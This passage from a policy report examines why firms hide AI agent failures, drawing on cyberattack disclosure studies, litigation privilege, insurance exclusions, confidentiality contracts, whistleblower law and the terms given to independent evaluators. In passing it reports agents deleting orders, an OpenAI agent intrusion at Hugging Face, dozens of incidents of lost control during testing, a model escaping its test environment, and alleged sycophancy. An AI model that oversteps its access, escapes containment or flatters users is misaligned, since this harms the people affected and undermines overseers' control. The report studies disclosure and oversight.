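| Disclosed: the firm announced the attack before outsiders found it, or at the same time | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| Withheld: the firm knew for at least two days and said nothing, and an outsider found the attack | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| Immaterial: an outsider found the attack, and the firm called it minor or did not respond | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

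Only the falls after withheld attacks were statistically distinguishable from zero. A company worth €1 billion would lose about €36 million after a withheld attack and €7 million after a disclosed one, based on the 30-day figures.

The withheld attacks were also more severe, so that gap can't be attributed to concealment alone. They averaged 4.92 on a ten-point severity index, against 4.32 for disclosed attacks. Where firms later quantified the damage, it averaged 1.81% of market value for withheld attacks and 0.62% for disclosed ones, though only 32 firms across the two groups did so.

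Amir and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. After they controlled for the damage that firms reported, withheld attacks were still associated with an extra fall of about 2.3 percentage points in the first days. This result rests on 38 cases and is only marginally significant. To correct for the fact that firms choose which attacks to hide, they then compared companies incorporated in states that require firms to notify the attorney general of certain breaches with companies incorporated elsewhere. The negative effect of withholding disappeared, but the corrected estimate is noisy and changes sign between the short and the long period.

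If exposure costs a firm only as much as disclosure would have, K equals D, and the firm gains by staying silent whenever p is below 1. The retailer example sets K at two and a half times D, which assumes a heavy penalty for concealment, but the share-price evidence for such a penalty is weak.

A little more evidence suggests that long concealment is expensive. When outsiders found an attack more than two weeks after the firm had, the share price fell by an average of 4.83% over the longer period, compared with 1.30% when they found it sooner. The difference is again only marginally significant. Only 20 firms waited at least two weeks and then announced the attack themselves, but they did no worse than firms that announced sooner. A retailer that has already kept quiet for a month may therefore still do better by disclosing than by waiting for someone else to do it.

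### How suspicious investors have to be

Amir and colleagues also used Dye's model to estimate when managers disclose. In the model, investors mark down every silent firm by q × A, where q is the chance that it is hiding an attack and A is the average damage from hidden attacks. Managers gain by disclosing an attack that did less damage than q × A, because the announcement shows investors that the loss is smaller than the markdown. They stay silent about worse attacks.

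The researchers set A at 3.56%, based on the withheld attacks. They assumed disclosed losses were spread evenly between zero and the dividing line, so the line is twice the average disclosed loss of 0.72%, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives a q of about 40%. On this estimate, managers disclose once investors think there is a 40% chance an attack has happened.

This figure measures investors' suspicion, not p, the chance of exposure, and it matches the retailer's break-even point of 0.4 only by coincidence. The estimate is also loose. The minimum is 20% if we don't assume an even spread, and firms' own damage figures give 69%. Even 20% is a high level of suspicion for a silent company. Listed companies disclosed only about 300 attacks in those six years, so investors had little reason to suspect a typical company that said nothing.

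Firms that withheld attacks also had fewer stock analysts following them than firms that disclosed attacks (10 on average, compared with 14), and they had reported more weaknesses in their financial controls. Firms whose top managers held more of their wealth in company shares and options, relative to salary, withheld 33% of attacks, compared with 23% at other firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018), a summary of the research, adds that firms most often justify silence by calling an attack immaterial, but that the true reason is probably the threat of lawsuits.

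In the same research, Amir and colleagues compared publicly known breaches from 2013 to 2015 with the totals that security companies had recorded, mostly without naming the victims. In the information industry, about 38% of breaches were publicly known, roughly eight times the average rate, so the average was near 5%. Known breaches include those that firms announced themselves, so the chance that a hidden breach became public was probably lower. A p of 0.05 for the retailer is therefore plausible.

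Share prices may not reflect the full cost of disclosure. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found only a short-lived market reaction when the public learned of a company's first hack, but effects on the company's policies for up to five years.

### Applying the evidence to agents

Firms' tendency to hide the worst hacks probably extends to agent failures, because it requires only that managers know more than outsiders and that outsiders are not very suspicious. Both conditions hold at least as strongly for agent failures.

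The chance of exposure, p, carries over less well from cyberattacks to agent failures. Many cyberattacks become public because someone outside the firm has a reason to reveal them or can see the damage. Hackers published passwords they had stolen from LinkedIn. Customers and card companies revealed the theft of card data from the retailer Target, which confirmed it three weeks after the breach. When an agent deletes a firm's internal records, no hacker is involved and there may be no evidence outside the firm, so p is probably lower than for a data breach. It is much higher for an agent that leaves thousands of posts on a public wiki. The rule therefore predicts more silence from deployers with internal agents than from developers whose agents reach other people's systems.

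It is harder to say how D and K differ. A hacked company is partly a victim, whereas the retailer chose to give an agent access to its orders and payments, so customers may blame it more. But the retailer can also blame the vendor, as a hacked company blames the hacker. Familiarity could matter too. Amir and colleagues cite earlier research in which the market's reaction to breaches shrank over the years, perhaps because investors saw that most companies recovered. If the public gets used to agent failures in the same way, disclosing one will hurt a firm less.

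The sample also covers only listed companies and leaves out every attack that stayed hidden. A privately owned retailer has no share price to fall, so its losses would come through customers, lenders and suppliers instead. The figures overstate how bad hidden attacks are if those attacks were milder than the exposed ones, and understate it if firms worked hardest to hide the most serious attacks.

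### Reasons to disclose anyway

Disclosure can also bring benefits, which a firm should subtract from D. If disclosing first let the retailer keep €500,000 of business it would otherwise lose, D would fall to €1.5 million and the break-even p would fall from 0.4 to 0.3.

One benefit of disclosing a failure before anyone else does is that the firm can explain the cause and describe the repair in its own words. OpenAI lost that chance with the German wiki and had to respond to other people's accounts. The advantage is largest when the failure is likely to become public anyway, so it mostly strengthens an existing case for disclosure. A firm that speaks early may also have to correct itself later.

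Disclosing failures earns a firm trust mainly from an audience that can check what it says. A large business customer is closer to Grossman's informed buyer than a shopper is, because it can demand logs or ask directly whether an agent has failed, and it would become suspicious if the firm refused to answer. A developer could also build trust by publishing failures regularly, since a sudden gap would then look odd. But a firm that admits small failures won't necessarily admit a large one, so its record of small admissions is weak evidence. The companies in the cyberattack study disclosed their milder attacks and withheld the more severe ones.

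A firm may also want to warn others. If a flaw in the vendor's model caused the deletions, other companies using the model could lose orders too. A warning mostly benefits those companies, some of which compete with the retailer, so a firm that considers only its own interests will warn too rarely. The vendor has a stronger motive, because every further failure harms one of its customers. But either company can warn them privately, and the public may learn nothing about the failure.

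The largest developers can also use a failure to influence regulation. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI asked California to strengthen an AI safety law that the company had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI said such safeguards had caused it "great cost and delays". Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said competitors may find those costs harder to absorb.

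OpenAI's request shows that a developer can get some use out of a failure that everyone knows about. A mid-sized retailer has much less to gain from such a request, because no legislature is likely to rewrite a law at its suggestion. OpenAI made the request after the breach was public, so the request is not evidence that the company disclosed in the hope of influencing the law.

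## How liability and insurance discourage written reports

A firm that keeps an agent failure quiet still has to find out what went wrong, and it would normally write up the findings. If someone sues, that report may be the most useful evidence the plaintiff can get. Lawyers and insurers therefore often discourage firms from writing one, which leaves less for regulators and the public to find later.

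### How a report becomes evidence

The problem is clearest in the United States, where plaintiffs can demand far more of their opponent's documents than in most EU countries. Suppose the retailer whose purchasing agent deleted 30,000 orders also sells to Americans, and some of them sue it there.

1. An engineer writes a report on the failure. The agent never needed permission to delete orders, a colleague had pointed this out in March, and removing the permission would have cost €5,000.
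2. Customers sue for negligence, meaning that the retailer failed to take reasonable care and so caused them a loss. As soon as the retailer can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it has to preserve the relevant documents.
3. During discovery, the stage at which each side obtains the other's evidence, the customers' lawyers ask for the report and the March message.
4. They use both to prove what the retailer knew, when it knew it, and how cheaply it could have acted.

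American courts often assess reasonable care with Judge Learned Hand's formula. A firm is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the chance of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the engineer also put the yearly chance of a mass deletion at 2% and the loss at €1 million, then P × L is €20,000 for one year, four times the cost of the precaution. Without the engineer's estimates, the customers' lawyers would have to pay experts to produce these numbers.

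A firm takes less legal risk by repairing an agent than by explaining the repair in writing. US federal evidence rules stop opponents from using a later repair to prove negligence, but courts have often allowed the investigation that led to the repair as evidence.

Developers already face lawsuits that cite internal warnings. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes claims that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (overly flattering). These are only allegations, and they concern a chatbot, not an agent, but proof that such a warning existed would make it much harder for a developer to argue that nobody saw the danger.

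### Legal privilege and the Capital One ruling

Legal privilege lets a firm withhold certain communications with lawyers, and work prepared for litigation, from its opponents. In the United States, attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice. It can extend to communications with a technical consultant who helps the lawyer give that advice. Work-product protection covers material that a firm or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit.

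Neither protects the underlying facts. The retailer might be able to withhold a consultant's analysis, but not the agent's activity logs. It also could not make the March message privileged by later forwarding it to a lawyer.

Companies often call a lawyer first after a cyberattack. The lawyer hires the investigators, directs their work and receives their findings, so that the company can later argue that the investigation served a legal purpose. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020 (cited in Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023).

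In July 2019, after a breach exposed the data of about 100 million customers, the bank Capital One hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The bank and the law firm signed an agreement with the security company Mandiant, which was to work under the law firm's direction and deliver its report to the lawyers. Customers sued and asked for the report.

In June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, in *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*, ordered the bank to produce it. The court asked two questions:

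- **Was litigation a real likelihood when Mandiant wrote the report?** It was, and neither side disputed this.
- **Would Mandiant have written essentially the same report without the prospect of litigation?** Capital One had to prove that it would not, and failed.

Capital One's existing contract with Mandiant was a problem for the bank. The contract, from January 2019, already covered the same services, and the main changes after the breach were a reference to the incident and the law firm's role. Capital One paid first from a retainer it had classed as a "business critical" expense, then from its cybersecurity budget, and only later relabelled those payments as legal costs. The report also went to the board, the bank's financial regulators, its outside auditor and dozens of employees.

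The ruling gave the report to the lawyers for the bank's customers but did not make it public. They received it under a protective order, which limits what recipients may do with confidential material.

### Investigations that end without a report

Schwarcz and colleagues held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, technical investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One lawyer said that about 75% of cases led to a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least 75% now did not. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

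When lawyers allow a report, they often help to write it. One lawyer asked investigators to use no adjectives or adverbs. Several wanted no written recommendations, because a client might carry out three of nine and then suffer an attack that one of the other six would have prevented. Lawyers also joined important calls and let only a small group of decision-makers see the findings.

These precautions can make the next failure more likely. Investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that spoken advice gets lost when staff leave, and that technical teams struggle to get money for repairs without a document to show their managers. Some lawyers said a briefing was enough, but others disagreed.

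Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the client's security had been good, so the reports that exist probably give too favourable a picture of how firms fail. Readers can infer little about how serious a failure was from the lack of a report, which in a badly run firm may be deliberate.

The interviews explain the practice better than they show how common it is, because the researchers approached lawyers and investigators known for this work and did not interview companies' own general counsel. The interviews were also about cyberattacks, not AI agent failures.

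Most of these incentives should also apply to agent failures, but agents leave more evidence. Firms create agents' activity logs in the ordinary course of business, before any lawyer is involved, so privilege will rarely protect them. A firm worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep logs only briefly, although courts can sanction it for deleting them once it expects a lawsuit.

Privilege could also make the cause harder to find. The retailer and its vendor each hold part of the evidence, but sharing a privileged analysis with another company can end the protection. Their lawyers may therefore keep the two technical teams from working together.

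Regulators also have trouble obtaining written reports. One law firm told the researchers that it never gave regulators documents and only answered their questions orally. Another lawyer always complied with requests from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, because the client would have to deal with the agency again. One regulator rarely obtained reports but could often establish a violation without them. Avoiding a report therefore offers limited protection against an authority that can question the firm's engineers.

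### How insurance adds to the pressure

A standard US general liability policy, which covers claims by outsiders for injury or damage, requires the policyholder to notify the insurer of an accident that "may result in a claim". A firm that delays this private notice may lose its cover, so the insurer may hear of an agent failure before any customer does. Under these policies, a policyholder who makes payments or accepts obligations without the insurer's consent also normally does so at its own cost. A retailer that wanted to accept blame publicly and promise refunds would be wise to ask its insurer first.

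Cyber insurance brings lawyers in sooner after an incident. Many policies offer an emergency phone line, and one investigator said a lot of these calls go directly to a law firm. Insurers keep lists of approved lawyers, some at firms that handle thousands of incidents a year. Among the lawyers interviewed, those who got much of their work from insurers were especially likely to oppose a written report.

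Insurers almost never receive written findings either, although the findings would help them set prices. They mostly accept this because they also pay for any lawsuits that follow, and a report that reached the customers' lawyers could cost them more than the information is worth.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information, and they expect the same to happen with AI. This is a forecast based on evidence from cyber insurance. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI insurance and would benefit from a larger market for it.

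Exclusions for AI are a newer complication. By mid-2026 the position in the United States, as Trout and colleagues describe it, was as follows:

- The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording, had introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.
- WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance had filed exclusions of their own.
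- State regulators had approved more than 80% of the exclusion forms that insurers had filed.

Approval allows an insurer to use an exclusion but does not add it to anyone's policy. In March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents was still in policies that did not mention AI. To find out whether its own policy has an exclusion, a firm has to read the attached endorsements and check them again at each renewal. The standard exclusion defines generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. An agent built on a language model would almost certainly fit this definition.

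An exclusion gives a firm another reason to be vague about the cause of a failure. If the retailer blames the agent in its report, the insurer may refuse to pay. The retailer has a better argument for payment if it blames staff for setting the permissions too broadly, as Amazon did after its cloud interruption, though a broadly worded exclusion could still apply. If the retailer lies to the insurer, it could lose its cover altogether.

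Insurers could also give firms a reason to write reports. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of one foreign insurer that refused to pay until it saw the investigators' report. Trout and colleagues want insurers to encourage or require such reports before settling major claims. They point out that insurers can't easily enforce an exclusion for faults in the underlying model without logs, because nobody can otherwise tell whether the model or the retailer's own setup caused the loss. If insurers follow this advice, firms will write more reports, but the public won't necessarily see them.

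### What concealment cost Uber and Cruise

Declining to write a report is usually lawful, but deceiving an authority can be a crime. In 2016 hackers stole the data of 57 million Uber passengers and drivers while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Joseph Sullivan, Uber's security chief, did not tell the commission about the theft. He arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign confidentiality agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

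Uber's new management disclosed the breach in 2017, and the company paid $148 million in a settlement with the US states a year later. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the commission's investigation and of concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025. Sullivan hid the breach from an agency that was already asking about Uber's security, so the case doesn't make silence a crime in general. But it gives managers a personal reason to refuse to help colleagues mislead an investigation.

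The case of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, is a closer parallel because it involved an autonomous system. In October 2023, another car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise omitted the dragging from early accounts to regulators.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
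| --- | --- | --- |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |

These penalties total about $2.1 million, which is trivial next to the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. California suspended them within weeks, saying that the vehicles were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and competition.

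The crash alone might have led to a suspension, so concealment did not cause all of that damage. But for a company that needs a regulator's permission to operate, the threat to its licence is a much stronger reason to give a full account than the fines are. The retailer needs no permit to run a purchasing agent, so it has less to fear.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In the EU, missing evidence will soon be riskier for some companies. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. The company's knowledge therefore matters less than in the American example.

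Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court has to protect trade secrets. Two presumptions then help the claimant:

- If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it.

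The company can rebut either presumption. A company that never wrote a report has not withheld one, so the lack of a report would not by itself trigger the first presumption. But its logs are still evidence, and under the directive's preamble it may have to create new documents by compiling information it already holds. Without a proper investigation, the company may find it harder to rebut a presumption, so its lawyers have a reason to want a proper investigation.

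The directive does not cover most losses of the kind the retailer suffered. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they do not use professionally. This excludes misdirected payments and a company's deleted orders. The directive also applies mainly to those who make or supply a product, so a deployer that only uses a finished agent will seldom be liable under it. A consumer whose agent deleted family photographs, however, could have a claim against the agent's maker.

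### California's action against OpenAI

Many lawyers would warn a client that being open about a failure invites lawsuits, and OpenAI's experience after the Hugging Face intrusion seems to support that warning. The company admitted its role in July 2026. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

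The California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) describes the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, which alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. The state argues that this created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the public at large, and broke California's Unfair Competition Law. The state still has to prove these allegations.

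The state drew on OpenAI's own admissions. Bonta calls the intrusion one of at least 80 incidents, and the announcement says OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents that many times during testing. Outsiders would have struggled to find many of those cases. A lawyer could reasonably tell another developer that OpenAI's disclosures made a single accident look like part of a pattern.

But the state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight, and that it has not answered detailed questions about the 80 incidents. If the state is right, OpenAI's legal trouble comes partly from reassuring statements that its own records contradict.

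The case doesn't show what would have happened if OpenAI had stayed silent, because Hugging Face had already found and announced the intrusion. Investigators might well have traced the agents to OpenAI anyway, and the company would then also have been accused of concealment. In a separate case about ChatGPT, Florida has already accused OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings (Fischer, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*).

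Forkast reports that a coalition of other states, led by Iowa, has demanded records about the intrusion and warned OpenAI that it could face sanctions if it fails to preserve documents. Discarding old test logs after that warning would be a serious legal risk for OpenAI.

A fairer test would be a case where a developer volunteered a failure nobody else had found. Anthropic and Meta may have done this when they disclosed that their models had hacked real systems. California's announcements of the OpenAI subpoena and lawsuit mention no action against either company over those cases. This is only mild evidence against the lawyers' warning, because only a few months have passed and a state can take much longer to sue.

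## How contracts and confidentiality rules keep failures private

Even if a retailer is willing to risk lawsuits by publishing an account of its AI agent's failure, its contract with the vendor probably limits what it can disclose and may prohibit publication. Customers who know about the failure may have agreed in a settlement not to discuss it, and the employees and outside evaluators who understand the cause are bound by their own confidentiality terms.

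### Between the vendor and the retailer

A confidentiality clause stops each company from passing on what the other tells it in confidence. The clause in Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms covers anything a party would reasonably understand to be confidential, and the recipient may share it only with people who need it, such as employees and advisers. Under those terms, the retailer could tell anyone that its agent deleted 30,000 orders and misdirected €400,000, because it learned this from its own records. If the vendor's engineers then explained that a model update had caused the deletions, the retailer could share that explanation with its lawyer but not with its customers or other companies that use the model.

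Most such clauses exempt disclosures that the law requires, so a contract rarely prevents a mandatory incident report, but it may well prevent a voluntary one. If the law does not require a report of the failure, the retailer may need the vendor's consent to send the vendor's explanation to a regulator.

Some contracts also restrict publishing test results. Oracle's database licences have long required customers to get its consent before publishing benchmarks. Amazon Web Services lets customers publish them if they include everything a reader would need to repeat the test. Suppose the retailer runs the purchasing task 100 times on a copy of its database, and the agent deletes orders in four of the runs. The retailer would need permission to publish that figure under a clause like Oracle's. A clause like Amazon's would let it publish the figure, but only with its instructions to the agent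 and its test data, which might reveal more about its business than it wants competitors to know.

An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from certain claims. Software vendors most often offer one for claims that their product infringes a copyright or patent, which would not cover losses from deleted orders. If the retailer has negotiated a broader indemnity, it will usually have to notify the vendor promptly, let the vendor run the defence, and admit nothing without the vendor's agreement. The vendor, which has many other customers to consider, then largely controls what the retailer says about the failure.

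Notice clauses, by contrast, require one company to tell the other about certain failures. The European Commission's standard contract clauses for companies that handle personal data on another's behalf require notice of a data breach "without undue delay". The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and roughly how many people it affects. If the vendor gave the retailer such a notice, the retailer could pass the information to the data protection authority and, where the law requires it, to customers. But the clauses cover only personal data, so a payment to the wrong supplier would not normally trigger them. A retailer that wants notice of other agent failures has to negotiate for it. The AI Act separately requires deployers of high-risk systems to inform the provider of serious incidents.

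### Between the retailer and its customers

The retailer may have a legal duty to tell customers about the deletion. Under EU data protection law, accidentally destroying personal data counts as a breach even if no outsider sees it, and the deleted orders contained names and addresses. The retailer must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must notify customers only if the risk to them is high. Losing an order for shoes is unlikely to meet that threshold, though losing an order for medical supplies might. Even when the retailer must notify customers, the law does not specifically require it to mention that an AI agent caused the loss.

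Business customers often have a contractual right to service credits, which are discounts for downtime. Suppose the retailer also rents its ordering software to smaller shops for €10,000 a month and promises it will work 99.9% of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A 13-hour interruption, as long as the one at Amazon, would reduce availability to 98.2%, and under a typical contract each shop might then get a 10% credit, or €1,000. The shops get the credit whatever the cause, so the retailer can give it without explaining what went wrong. If an agent sends wrong orders while the software keeps running, the shops get no credit.

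Confidential settlements hide more. A supplier that is owed €50,000 may accept €55,000 and promise to keep quiet about the payment and what led to it. Both sides gain, but other suppliers and customers lose out because they might have acted differently if they had known. If the supplier settles before it sues, there may be no court record either.

This works best when few people know about the failure. The retailer can pay one supplier to stay silent, but it cannot realistically pay thousands of shoppers. US law also stops businesses from using standard terms to ban honest customer reviews, though this rule does not cover individually negotiated settlements. No settlement can bind people who did not sign it, and courts will generally not let one prevent a witness from answering a subpoena. In the earlier cost comparison, a settlement lowers p, the chance of exposure, most when the only outsider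 who understands the failure is the one being paid.

### What employees may say, and to whom

Confidentiality clauses in employment contracts usually cover nearly everything a person learns at work, and they still apply after the person leaves. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements also put departing employees at risk of losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after the press published them.

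OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) classes "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct, but always allows staff to go to an outside authority without notifying the company. The authorities it lists include regulators, law enforcement and Congress, but not independent evaluators such as METR. A safety researcher who shares the same document with California's attorney general and with METR could therefore be protected for the first disclosure and lose their job over the second.

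California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has a similar limit. Besides its duty to report critical safety incidents, the law forbids developers of the most advanced models to silence or punish certain employees who raise concerns. Three conditions apply:

- **The person** must be an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
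- **The concern** must be a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law reserves that term for risks on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe it but does not have to be right.
- **The recipient** must be the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

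Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The criticism is fair for agent failures. An engineer in another department may be the first to see a failure and fall outside the definition, and most of the failures in 2025 and 2026 were far from catastrophic. Nobody at the retailer qualifies, since it does not train frontier models. California's older whistleblower law protects employees generally, but only when they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law, and an agent can do a lot of damage even when the employer has broken no law.

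EU law protects more people. Its whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, covers contractors, former employees, job applicants and suppliers' staff as well as employees. An employment contract cannot waive these rights. However, the report must concern a breach of EU law, and the retailer's purchasing agent is probably not a high-risk system, so its failure may not breach the AI Act. An engineer there would do better to report the lost customer data, because the directive also covers data protection.

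| Who hears about it | SB 53 protects the employee? | EU directive protects the person? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A manager or internal investigator | Yes | Yes |
| A public authority | Yes, if it is the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, if it is responsible for that area of law |
| A journalist or outside evaluator | No | Only in limited circumstances |

According to OpenAI's summary for its EU staff, those limited circumstances include an earlier report that led to no appropriate action in time and an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. They also include a reasonable belief that an authority would expose the person to retaliation or that someone may destroy evidence. The unnamed OpenAI employees who spoke to Reuters about the German wiki could not have relied on SB 53, whatever they knew, because its list of recipients does not include news agencies.

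### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety employees

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR. OpenAI said on 1 October that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the information had gone to an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

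The three published their own account a week later:

- **Korbak** said a manager told him, with no details and nothing in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- **Balesni** said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. By his account, he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
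- **Wang** had a different explanation, which involved no evaluator. OpenAI told her it was because she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that she reported an accidental click on a sensitive message within minutes.

OpenAI disputed this, saying in a statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an evaluator (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). METR declined to comment. OpenAI did not publish the specific reasons for the dismissals or connect them to METR, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI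 over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. OpenAI may have had good grounds that it could not describe without revealing more confidential information or exposing itself to a lawsuit. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that OpenAI was still developing its internal policies during the Hugging Face investigation. They ask it to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. Until it does, a cautious employee will probably tell evaluators less than the rules allow, whoever is right about this case.

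Earlier, in 2024, OpenAI dismissed two other safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner said the main official reason for his dismissal was a memo he had sent to outside researchers after removing the confidential parts, according to *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*.

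### What outside evaluators may publish

Evaluators with access to a developer's internal records can find failures that no customer would see. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that a METR team would get access much like an employee's and would publish its own findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

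According to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports and can require METR to remove only information in narrow categories set in advance. Anthropic's terms were broader for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Two of OpenAI's evaluators have described their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week project, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for a four-month project.

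| Agreement | What the developer may have removed | What the evaluator may say about removals | Other limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic, terms of October 2026 | Narrow categories, such as customer data, privileged legal material and model architecture | Whether METR thinks they were justified | Anthropic cannot veto publication |
| METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic used this right, and whether findings depended on what it removed | Some removals are hard even to describe |
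| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions | No published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable" | How removals affected its conclusions | Information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |

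OpenAI can also ask its evaluators to delay publication. Under Apollo's terms, an evaluator could announce that the retailer's purchasing agent was unsafe even if the retailer objected, but perhaps without the logs that prove it. An engineer's remark that colleagues had known since March would stay out of the report unless the retailer confirmed it or the evaluator found the message itself.

Transluce's restriction on internal models matters most for agent failures. The OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub was unreleased, so Transluce could not have published a similar finding under these terms. It would still give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members have power over the company, but the public would not learn of them.

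Evaluators can find only what their access allows. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access in September, but the pilot looks much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff for the project and decides on each request for more access, though Transluce may publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

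The right to describe such limits has already proved useful. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls OpenAI's agreement on this point essential to the project. Less than three weeks after that announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. Without that right, Apollo might have had to publish its report without saying how narrow the assessment was, and readers might have assumed it was thorough.

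### Good reasons for confidentiality

Some secrecy protects people other than the firm. The retailer's logs contain its customers' names, addresses and purchases, and publishing them in full would be a second, worse data breach. Describing a flaw before the vendor has fixed it could help attackers exploit it at every other company that uses the same model. Security researchers commonly give a vendor about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details.

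Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate reason to keep failures private, though a weaker one from the public's point of view. If the retailer disclosed its logs, competitors would see what it pays each supplier. Anthropic argues that some of its safety information is commercially sensitive and that some could help malicious actors.

These reasons mostly justify withholding details, and they justify withholding the details of unfixed flaws only temporarily. The retailer could announce that an AI agent had deleted 30,000 orders, and when, without naming customers, revealing prices or helping an attacker. A firm that cites privacy or security as its reason for saying nothing probably has another motive.

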